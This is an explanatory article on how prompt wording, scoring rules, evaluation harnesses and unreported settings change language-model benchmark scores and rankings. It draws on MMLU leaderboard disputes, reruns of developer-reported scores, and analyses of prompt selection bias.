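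The model therefore still contains the information needed to tell a positive review from a negative one when the prompt is vague. But the probes learned the task from labeled examples, so their success doesn't prove that the model had classified the review itself. On MMLU, where the answer isn't stated in the text, instructive prompts made the probes for Llama 3.1 significantly more accurate. This suggests the instructions affected how the model processed the question as well as how it gave the answer.

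Pecher and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers, where the probes' accuracy fell to about chance. That conclusion is doubtful because the drop may come from the probes themselves. The label logits are a linear function of the final hidden state (after a rescaling), so a well-trained probe on that state should do about as well as probability scoring, which reached 85% on SST-2.

A counting task shows that wording can cause errors at different points in the same model. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five versions of an instruction to count repeated tokens, where the right answer was 10. With the original wording, the hidden state entering a late layer favored 10, but the model answered 14. With two other wordings, the state already favored 8, which was also the model's answer. Better scoring can't recover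 a right answer with those two wordings, because the error is there before the model writes anything.

### Sensitivity inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function and ask how far its output can move when one prompt replaces another with the same meaning. Let Δ*h* be the difference between the two prompts' hidden states at some layer, and let *g* be the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability of the right answer reacts to small changes in the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line near one point, gives

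|Δ log *p*| ≲ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of Δ*h* grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the product from rising. Liu and Chu found similar trends in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters and concluded that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them together.

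However, an upper bound only limits how large a difference can be, so two prompts can have a high bound and still give identical answers. The approximation is also meant for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Finally, prompts whose states differ can still lead to similar processing. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the change a prompt makes to the internal representation is largely stable across rewordings.

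To test whether the distance matters, Liu and Chu copied a hidden state from one prompt's run into the other's and let the model continue. Without copying, the log-probabilities of the right answer in Qwen1.5 4B differed between the prompts by 2.49 on average, a 12-fold difference in probability. Copying three quarters of the way through the layers reduced this to 0.73, or about twofold. The experiment confirms, unsurprisingly, that the difference passes through the hidden states, but it doesn't explain why the states differ.

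Liu and Chu found that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. But a template can change logits a lot without changing any answer. Suppose the letters A to D have logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1 under one template and 2, 0, −1 and −2 under another. Every logit has dropped by 3, yet A is still the choice and the letters' relative probabilities are the same. Separately, Liu and Chu found that log-probabilities moved by similar amounts for right and wrong letters, which is consistent with shared shifts like this one. At least four of their 12 templates also neither ask for a letter nor end with "Answer:", so part of the template effect again comes from underspecified prompts.

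Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use a finer measure on 50 open models. They look at how much words contribute jointly, beyond what they contribute separately. If *v* is the log-odds of the right answer, the interaction between two words is

*I* = *v*(both words) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

where a mask token replaces each missing word. In the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, the words might give 0.2 and 0.1 alone, 1.5 together and 0 when both are missing. The interaction is then 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.2.

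The paper's sensitivity score compares the strong interactions under templates that differ only in details such as capital letters and separators. It divides the absolute change in each interaction by the average size of the two effects, then averages the results. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and the maximum score of 2 is reached if every effect reverses its sign. The models scored between 1.268 (Qwen2.5 72B Instruct) and 1.752 (Mistral 7B v0.3). Even the lowest score is large, because an effect that kept its sign would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its size to score that high.

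Most of the strong interactions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues regard this as hidden instability, but it could also mean that many of the changes cancel out and have little practical importance. The method may also inflate the changes, since calculating an interaction among *k* words involves adding and subtracting 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has a small independent error, the error in the total grows by a factor of √(2ᵏ), which is 16 for eight words. This may help explain why interactions among many words were the least stable.

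The comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores. Almost all instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions, and solved examples reduced sensitivity, with most of the reduction coming from the first example. Both results fit the idea that sensitivity comes from underspecified prompts, which leave the task unclear. But larger models were also less sensitive than smaller ones from the same series, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, were more sensitive than ordinary ones. These comparisons used the same prompts, so underspecification alone can't explain the differences.

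*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) links changes inside a Qwen model to its mistakes. It examined 27 cases in which rewriting the prompt without changing the task turned a right answer into a wrong one. Adjusting the output of a single attention component, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, repaired 13 of them. Comparable adjustments in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. The repaired failures therefore have an identifiable cause inside the model, at least for this model and this set of rewrites.

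### Clear prompts and well-read answers

The studies on the two sides mostly measure different things. Rewording a prompt can change a model's hidden states without changing the label it predicts, and can change many predicted labels without changing accuracy. Large internal changes are therefore compatible with the steady accuracies that Hua and colleagues report.

The tests explain most of the extreme accuracy results. Moving from probability scoring to judged answers removed 98% of the variance across templates for Llama 2 7B Chat and even more for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Underspecified prompts explain nearly all of the variance for base Llama 3.1 on MMLU and up to two thirds on SST-2, but not the results on AG News. These figures apply to models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, many of them scored with prompts that didn't lead naturally to a label.

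Scores still vary somewhat between prompts when the model is instruction-tuned, each prompt names the task and the labels, and the model writes its answer. In that setting, with chat markers added, Llama 3.1 averaged 92.7% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On AG News it averaged 77.7% with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so switching from one sensible prompt to another could easily change the score by 5 points or more.

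More variation remains on single items. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of it a ranking of templates from best to worst leaves unexplained:

unexplained share = 1 − (best-to-worst gap on the whole dataset) / (average best-to-worst gap on one item).

The share is 100% if two prompts have the same accuracy but get different items right. It averaged 54% in Sadrieh's experiments and exceeded 70% on ANLI (an entailment test) and WiC (which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). The template that is best on average is therefore often not the best for a given text, and choosing it doesn't remove the flips.

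Training can reduce this variation. Sadrieh trained models on several templates at once and changed how the training software combined the updates from each. In fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variance on single items, with little loss of accuracy. So at least that part of the sensitivity came from the models.

There is less evidence for the newest models, since neither Hua nor Pecher and their colleagues tested any released after April 2025. In later tests, paraphrasing questions still lowered GPT-5's score on Brittlebench, while layout barely affected GPT 5.4 once its prompt included a full codebook. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested image-and-text models that score recorded attempts at a task, and found that paraphrasing the instructions could still change which scores were higher. In those tests, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.1 more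 robust but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less robust.

Some of the remaining sensitivity may still come from underspecified prompts. The instructive AG News prompts list "world", "sports", "business" and "technology", but none gives a rule for classifying a story about a foreign software company. As with the dates in TREC, small differences in wording could change which label the model chooses, and human annotators without a rule might disagree too.

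## Why do different groups get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark?

The experiments described so far changed one or two settings and kept the rest fixed. Published scores for the same model rarely come from protocols that similar, because each group picks its own data, prompt, scoring rule and software. Readers often can't find out which of these differed.

Most well-documented disagreements are about MMLU scores, because nearly every developer reports one. MMLU prompts usually contain five solved examples, so these results are few-shot, but zero-shot tests involve the same choices about prompt wording and protocol.

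### The Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models on four benchmarks, including MMLU. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's paper, and that LLaMA 65B ranked below the smaller Falcon 40B. The leaderboard took its scores from EleutherAI's evaluation harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares these two versions of the test with a third from HELM, Stanford's evaluation software.

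All three versions put five solved examples before the question, and their prompts were nearly the same. They differed mainly in how they read the answer:

| | Original (Berkeley) | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | names the subject | names the subject | none |
| Before the question | nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | nothing | nothing | "Choices:" |
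| Model's answer | most probable of the four letters | most probable next token, whatever it is | most probable full answer (letter and text) |

Hugging Face ran eight models through each version. The accuracies, in percent with the rank in parentheses, were:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 (1) | 63.7 (1) | 48.8 (2) |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 (2) | 58.3 (2) | 45.7 (3) |
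| Falcon 40B | 55.8 (3) | 57.1 (3) | 52.7 (1) |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 (4) | 47.1 (4) | 37.7 (4) |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 (5) | 33.9 (5) | 34.2 (6) |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 (6) | 27.5 (7) | 34.0 (7) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 (7) | 25.6 (8) | 33.3 (8) |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 (8) | 27.8 (6) | 35.0 (5) |

The original code and HELM give scores within 0.2 points of each other for the three largest LLaMA models. HELM gives no credit when the most probable next token isn't a letter, so the close scores suggest that the five examples had taught these models to answer with a letter.

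Scoring the full answer narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 38 points to 19, because the strong models lost points and the weakest gained some. GPT-NeoX 20B, RedPajama 7B and Falcon 7B were close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick a letter, but they scored 33% to 35% on full answers. Perhaps they could recognize a plausible answer but not connect it to its letter.

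LLaMA 65B lost 14.8 points under the harness and Falcon 40B only 3.1, which put Falcon first. A separate fault in the harness, which users described in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, probably contributed to this. If the harness converts the prompt and the answer into tokens separately, the answer can begin with a token that would never follow the prompt in ordinary text, and the model may then give even a correct answer a low probability. One user reported that only LLaMA models were affected. This is probably because tokenizers differ in how they treat the start of a string.

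The same user credited the tokenization fix with raising LLaMA 65B to 63.7%, while Hugging Face attributed the low result to full-answer scoring. Neither source gives a score with only one of the two changed. Falcon 40B, which the tokenization fault apparently didn't affect, allows a rough comparison. It scored about 3 points lower under the harness than under the original code, while LLaMA 13B and LLaMA 30B, whose original scores were just below and above Falcon's, lost 9.3 and 12.7 points. The fault may therefore account for most of LLaMA's loss, unless the two families also differ in how well they handle full answers.

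The thread also cites an independent rerun that gave LLaMA 65B about 63% and Falcon 40B only 49%. One commenter rejected the rerun because its code had the models generate answers instead of comparing the options' probabilities. But HELM also relies on what the model would write, and it gave Falcon 40B 57.1%. Falcon 40B therefore had four MMLU scores, from 49% to 57.1%.

Contributors then rewrote the harness's version of MMLU to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard. Hugging Face had also considered using whichever version gave the highest average score, to bring out as much of each model's ability as possible. It thought this would favor the original code, but its own figures put HELM's average slightly higher, at 42.6% against 42.3% for the original. That difference is too small for the rule to be much use.

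### MMLU scores from developers

Hugging Face could repair its leaderboard because it ran every model itself. But developers announce their own MMLU scores, and nobody requires them to use the same protocol. In May 2024, Mai and Liang complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that many of these scores weren't comparable.

One example is Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, which compared that model's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4 had answered directly after five examples. Gemini Ultra had used "chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing", in which the model writes many step-by-step solutions and returns the most common answer if enough of them agree, or a single greedy answer if they don't. When Gemini Ultra also answered directly after five examples, it scored 83.7%, which turns its 3.6-point lead into a 2.7-point deficit.

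Mai and Liang also found that many developers didn't publish enough of their prompts for anyone to recreate them, and that most didn't report using an open-source harness. They reran 25 models themselves on all 57 subjects. Every model got the same five examples per subject and had to write a letter. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Reported by developer | Rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
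| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.0 | 62.6 | +1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |

The differences vary with how outsiders could access the model, which Mai and Liang don't mention. All eight models that outsiders could reach only through a company's interface scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with public weights scored 0.5 points higher than reported on average, and only four of them scored lower. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so the standard error of an 80% score is about 0.3 points, and chance can't explain a consistent drop of 3 points.

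Scores may differ partly because the standard prompts suited the closed models less well. Anthropic's interface rejected them for Claude 2 and required a dialogue format. Claude 3 replied in whole sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter. OpenAI and Google had also tested private snapshots of GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so outsiders may have been running slightly different models. A developer can also try several prompts and report the best score, which is harder to hide when anyone can download the model and check.

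Two groups that report using five examples can still differ in the rest of their protocol. With five examples, Google reported 71.8% for Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mai and Liang got 70.0%, and another group of outside researchers got 65.2%.

### Settings that often go unreported

Solved examples in a prompt show a model both the task and the answer format, so changing the number of examples can affect how well the model understands the task or follows the format. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including MMLU's computer security questions. When the task was to extract attack techniques from text, each model's score varied by a median of 7 points, and by up to 40, depending on whether the prompt gave no examples, gave a few examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scoring program read only the last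 line of each response, so some of the variation probably reflects where the models put their answers.

The software that runs a model can also change its score, because it usually applies the chat template, which wraps the prompt in chat markers. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three tuned models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters through five such programs. Two of them, Hugging Face's library and LangChain, used identical weights and the same underlying engine, so any difference had to come from how they handled the prompt. With greedy decoding, switching between these two changed Llama 3.2 1B's scores by an average of 4.9 points across 14 measures, but Gemma 3 1B's by only 0.2.

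These programs also have different defaults. If the evaluator sets nothing, vLLM stops a model's answer after 16 tokens and Hugging Face's library after 20, while Ollama sets no limit. Their default temperatures for Llama are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. Masoudian and colleagues compared Hugging Face's library with the four other programs under four groups of settings, which makes 16 comparisons per model. On MMLU, more than 5% of Llama's answers switched between right and wrong in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The same was true in 9 comparisons for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 4 for Gemma. They didn't test larger models, whose answers may change less.

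Groups can get different scores because they set different limits on the model's output, and a limit that works for one model can cut another off before it answers. The official code for RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, stops the output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 scored 0% under this rule because its output begins with reasoning that contains a line break. When Berriche and colleagues removed the rule and allowed enough tokens for the reasoning, the model scored 85.9%.

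Another benchmark, SecEval, limits output to five tokens. The evaluation ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which requires a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and found enough accidental matches to give GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

**Harness version.** LLaMA 65B's MMLU score went from 48.8% to 63.7% between two versions of the same harness, so a reported score needs the harness's version as well as its name. Hugging Face identified the exact revision of each program it compared. The released code can also contradict the paper. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but its script uses greedy decoding. For one security-trained model, Primus-Merged, using the script's settings instead of the paper's changed the score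 by 40 points and changed whether the answer was right on 274 of the 500 questions.

**Data subset.** HELM has published MMLU scores for the full test, but its older leaderboards used only five of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, college chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. These five have about 500 questions in total, so a 70% score has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 0.4 for the full test. They may also be harder or easier than the average subject. Sometimes outsiders can't run the full test. The SecBench paper reports 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 were released, and Berriche and colleagues could use only the 661 in English.

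**Numerical precision.** Computers round the results of calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because rounding removes each 0.004 when it is added alone, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Language models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are rounded coarsely. The type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the number of prompts processed together can all change the order of addition.

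In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues tested 12 combinations of these three things and found that greedy decoding didn't always produce the same output. When two tokens were nearly tied, rounding could reverse their order, and the texts diverged from that point. Using 32-bit numbers greatly reduced the problem. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats on a single processor. Repeated runs in the same format agreed when the model handled one prompt at a time, so randomness in the software didn't cause the differences between formats. Both studies concern long outputs such as solutions to math problems. A one-word label leaves much less room for divergence, and rounding should matter only when two labels are almost tied.

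**Model version.** A company can change the model behind a name without announcing it. Two papers that tested "GPT-4o" nine months apart may have tested different models, and a reader can't check without the dates of the runs. Even a fixed version may not give identical answers. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, sent the same requests twice to a fixed version of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. Between the two runs, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, nearly all on items where Jev had low confidence.

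### A developer's private harness

Some developers avoid the public harnesses. Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, built its own. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that small models often give correct answers in an unexpected format, which public harnesses can miss. The parsers in Liquid AI's harness account for how its own LFM2 models and competitors such as Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 format their answers.

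This is a reasonable response to the parsing failures described earlier. But the harness is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it, and a developer knows its own models' habits best. Liquid AI does describe its settings in some detail and warns that its scores may differ from others. On GSM8K, it gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 extra instructions and used a looser matching rule because Gemma did badly under the strict one. These choices favor competitors, which is some evidence of good faith.

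For MMLU, Liquid AI presents the five examples as earlier turns of a chat. The harness takes the model's most probable next token, strips spaces, and accepts it if it is one of the four letters. Otherwise it takes the most probable of the four. This method will nearly always give the same letter as Berkeley's original rule, so any difference from other groups' MMLU scores more likely comes from the chat format or the prompt's wording. Liquid AI's description gives the prompt wording for MMLU-Pro but not for MMLU.

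Protocols also differ within the report. Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model scores 55.2% on MMLU in English and 46.7% on MMMLU, a translated version of the test, and Liquid AI says that the model retains 84.5% of its performance. But the English test used five examples and the chat template, while the translated test used neither, so some of the 8.5-point drop may be due to the protocol rather than the language.

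### Repeating a published evaluation

Šuppa and Kopčan's November 2026 study shows how closely outsiders can follow a published protocol. They replaced the model in each of 24 papers on classification and related tasks from major language-processing conferences with Jev, keeping the test data, label definitions and metric where they could. They didn't rerun the original models, so the study mostly tests whether others can repeat an evaluation, and only occasionally whether the published number was right.

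They list at least one deviation from the original protocol for 18 of the 24 papers. They chose to make some of these changes, such as removing text that wasn't in English. Others were necessary because material was missing. For one paper on intent detection, they had to rebuild the test set because its creators hadn't released the exact texts or said which classes they had held out. That paper also gave no formula for its main F1 score. For another paper, they had to read the published scores off a bar chart.

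Šuppa and Kopčan could not reproduce one published result on BANKING77, a dataset of customer requests to a bank, so they left it out of their comparison. The original paper, by den Hengst and colleagues (2024), turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible intents that should contain the right one in a stated share of cases. Šuppa and Kopčan used the share printed in the paper, but a single misprinted setting could have caused the mismatch. The main result of a paper on legal documents also didn't match that paper's released predictions, although the result for another of its models matched exactly.

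These 24 papers are probably easier to repeat than most. Šuppa and Kopčan chose them from more than 18,000 and required each to describe and release its data well enough that a new model could be tested on it. Berriche and colleagues didn't filter this way within their field, and they found more gaps. They checked the documentation of each of their eight benchmarks for nine settings, including the prompt template, stop rule and treatment of unreadable answers. They couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

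Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored how much such papers report. They had spent an afternoon trying to work out why two sources gave the same model scores about ten points apart on a coding benchmark, and failed. Their audit, from May 2026, covers eight benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools) and four older static ones, including MMLU. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas:

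| Area | Static benchmarks | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Harness | not scored | 0.44 |
| Model settings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Cost | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Average over papers | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The harness requirement slightly raises the agent papers' average, which would be 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average. The gap comes from the other areas, especially cost and the description of the benchmark.

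One auditor assigned all the scores in a single pass, and 12 papers are too few to represent the field. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced each benchmark. A later paper that reports a new model's MMLU score may disclose more or less than the original MMLU paper, which scored 0.50 in the audit.

For static benchmarks, even the 0.66 is probably too high. Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't score the harness for these papers because they defined it in terms of tools, stopping rules and software environments, which mainly concern agents. But the harness category is also where they put the prompt, so a static benchmark could get full marks without printing its prompt template, even though no reader could then repeat the test exactly.

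## Do these effects change which model or method comes out ahead?

Someone choosing between two models may not mind that a protocol gives low scores, as long as it lowers both models' scores equally. In this invented example, four models take the same test under three prompts (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 75 |
| B | 76 | 68 | 77 |
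| C | 71 | 63 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 57 | 66 |

Prompt 2 lowers every model's score by 8 points compared with prompt 1, so their ranking stays the same. Prompt 3 lowers the average score by only 1 point, but model B overtakes model A.

The score of model *m* under prompt *p* can be split into three parts:

score(*m*, *p*) = *a*(*m*) + *b*(*p*) + *c*(*m*, *p*).

Here *a* is the model's general level, *b* is the prompt's effect on all models, and *c* is how well this prompt suits this model in particular. When two models get the same prompt, *b* cancels:

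score(A, *p*) − score(B, *p*) = [*a*(A) − *a*(B)] + [*c*(A, *p*) − *c*(B, *p*)].

A prompt therefore reverses two models only if it suits the weaker one better by more than the gap between them.

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

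Four models make six pairs. The rankings under prompts 1 and 3 differ only in the order of A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Prompts 1 and 2 give the same ranking, so their τ is 1, and a fully reversed ranking would have a τ of −1. The share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs changed order. τ weights all reversals equally, whether they involve the top two models or the bottom two, and whether the models were 20 points apart or practically tied.

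### Letters, symbols and scoring rules

The best-known test of leaderboard rankings comes from Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*. They ran 11 open models of the Llama 2 generation on MMLU without solved examples, first with the usual letter scoring and then with one thing changed at a time. The accuracies they list for the full test give these results:

| Change | τ with the original ranking | Largest move |
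|---|---|---|
| Leave the subject's name out of the instruction | 0.96 | 1 place |
| End with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" | 0.93 | 1 place |
| Shuffle the options, each keeping its letter | 0.89 | 2 places |
| Show the options but score their text | 0.71 | 4 places |
| Replace A to D with rare symbols | 0.64 | 4 places |
| Replace A to D with $, &, # and @ | 0.60 | 4 places |
| Score each option's text without showing the others | 0.53 | 5 places |
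| Put every correct answer at B | 0.53 | 8 places |
| Put every correct answer at A | 0.45 | 10 places |

Small wording changes hardly affected the ranking. Leaving out the subject's name reversed the order of only one pair of models, Yi-6B and Llama 2 70B Chat, whose scores had been 0.01 points apart. Changing the scoring rule or the option symbols reversed 15% to 24% of pairs.

The two largest changes in rank come from a test of position bias that put every correct answer at the same letter, which nobody would do in a real evaluation. Llama 2 7B rose from last place to first when the answer was always A, because it chose A so often. Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth to second when the answer was always B, which matches the shift of up to eight places that Alzahrani and colleagues highlight.

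They also shuffled the options while keeping the letters in their usual order, which is a more realistic change. Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, and τ was 0.56. But this test covered only three subjects with about 300 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of almost 3 points. Most of the models started within a few points of a neighbor, so chance alone would have reordered some of them.

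These models date from 2023, and newer ones have less letter bias. Still, the 3.6-point gap that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 is enough to reverse its ranking against a model with a similar score, if that model doesn't have the same bias.

### Paraphrased questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that rewording the questions lowers scores but largely preserves the models' ranking. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, then tested 34 models on them zero-shot. They simulated 1,000 reworded benchmarks, drawing one version of each question at random every time.

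On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the typical reworded test. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on a paraphrase, though the two averages may not cover the same questions. A typical model also changed its answer at least once across the six versions on 15% to 30% of questions. Yet the models ranked in nearly the same order by original score as by median reworded score. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that at most about one pair of models in twenty changed order.

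Two features of the experiment make stable rankings likely. First, the models' average accuracies ranged from 24%, the level of guessing, to 87%, and a drop of a few points can't reverse the order of two models that are 20 points apart. Second, the paraphrases differed from question to question, so wording that hurts a model on one question is offset by wording that helps it on another, and these effects mostly average out over thousands of questions. By contrast, a prompt template is the same for every question, and if it doesn't suit a model, the errors it causes add up. Lunardi and colleagues kept the template fixed, so their result doesn't show that rankings stay the same when the template changes.

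Heavier rewriting can reorder models. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) rewrites the test texts for embedding models in ways such as expanding, summarizing or translating them. The average rank correlation (τ) with the original model ranking was 0.76 on multilingual data but only 0.56 on English data. Translating a text into another language and back, which changes the text least, preserved the ranking best. Rankings from repeated runs of the same kind of rewriting were closer to each other than to the original ranking, so randomness in the rewriting wasn't the main cause of the reordering.

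### The case for trusting rankings

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings are more trustworthy than scores. His main evidence is from image classification in the 2010s. The models that did best on ImageNet, the field's central benchmark, also did best on many other datasets, even though their accuracies differed from one dataset to the next. When researchers trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, the ranking was the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* cites a similar result from 2019, in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on newly collected ImageNet test images but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same.

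Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. But he doesn't extend his confidence in rankings to language models, for two reasons.

The first is unequal preparation. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, whereas each language model's developer chooses its own training data, and some may include much more material that resembles the test. A worse model can then rank higher because it was trained on more of this material. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no labeled training data. Before this extra training, models ranked differently on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and afterwards the two rankings agreed much better. However, a model trained on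 the task first is no longer zero-shot, so this remedy does not measure zero-shot performance.

The second reason is that many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose A beats B on three tasks, B beats A on two, and the benchmark ranks models by their average place. A leads with an average of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a weak model C is added that comes last on the first three tasks but lands between B and A on the other two, A's average becomes (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/5 = 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads even though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracies instead of places avoids this particular problem.

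The image models' stable rankings show that changing the test data usually preserves the order. These models had no prompts, so their rankings aren't evidence about how changing the template, label words or scoring rule affects the order.

### What picking the best prompt gains

In the comparisons discussed so far, every model had the same prompt. But researchers who propose a new method usually write their own prompts for it, and may try several before settling on one.

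The gain from this can be calculated. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts whose scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability that all ten fall below a value *x*, measured in standard deviations from the average, is Φ(*x*)¹⁰, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that one of them does. The best score has an even chance of exceeding *x* when Φ(*x*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives Φ(*x*) = 0.933 and *x* = 1.50. The expected best is slightly higher, because the best score is occasionally very high:

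E[best of 10] = ∫ *x* · 10 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* = 1.54,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. With two prompts the expected best is 0.56 standard deviations above the average, with five it is 1.16, and with twenty 1.87.

For the base Llama 3.1 with instructive sentiment prompts, accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across prompts. If accuracies followed a bell curve, picking the best of ten such prompts would gain about 1.54 × 4.3 = 6.6 points over a typical one. The real gain is probably somewhat smaller, because accuracies bunch together near the ceiling.

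Some of the gain may be luck. A prompt can come out on top because it suits the model, or because it happened to do well on the items used to compare the prompts. If the true scores have a standard deviation of σ₁ across prompts and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of σ₂, then

- apparent gain = 1.54 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)
- share that carries over to new items = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

With accuracies around 85%, σ₂ is about 3.6 points for 100 items and 1.1 for 1,000. If σ₁ is 4.3, the gains in points are:

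| Items used to choose | Apparent gain | Carries over | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

If all ten prompts were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still appear to gain 5.5 points by chance on 100 items. Running every prompt on the same items reduces this chance gain, and testing the chosen prompt on fresh items removes it from the reported score.

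### Tuning one side of a comparison

A real gain from choosing a better prompt can also be mistaken for a gain from the method. Suppose a new method and an older baseline are equally good, and their scores vary across prompts in the same way. The researchers try ten prompts for their own method and report the best score, but run the baseline with only one. The new method's expected lead is then 6.6 points. Each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, and ten of them belong to the new method, so it wins 91% of the time. Even if it were truly 3 points worse, its expected lead would be 3.6 points.

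Researchers can favor their own method without intending to cheat. They naturally revise their own prompt when a result looks wrong, but have less reason to revise a baseline's prompt, especially if they copy its score from an earlier paper. The comparison is fairer if they try the same number of prompts for both, or report the average over prompts for both. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) call for ranking models over many prompts.

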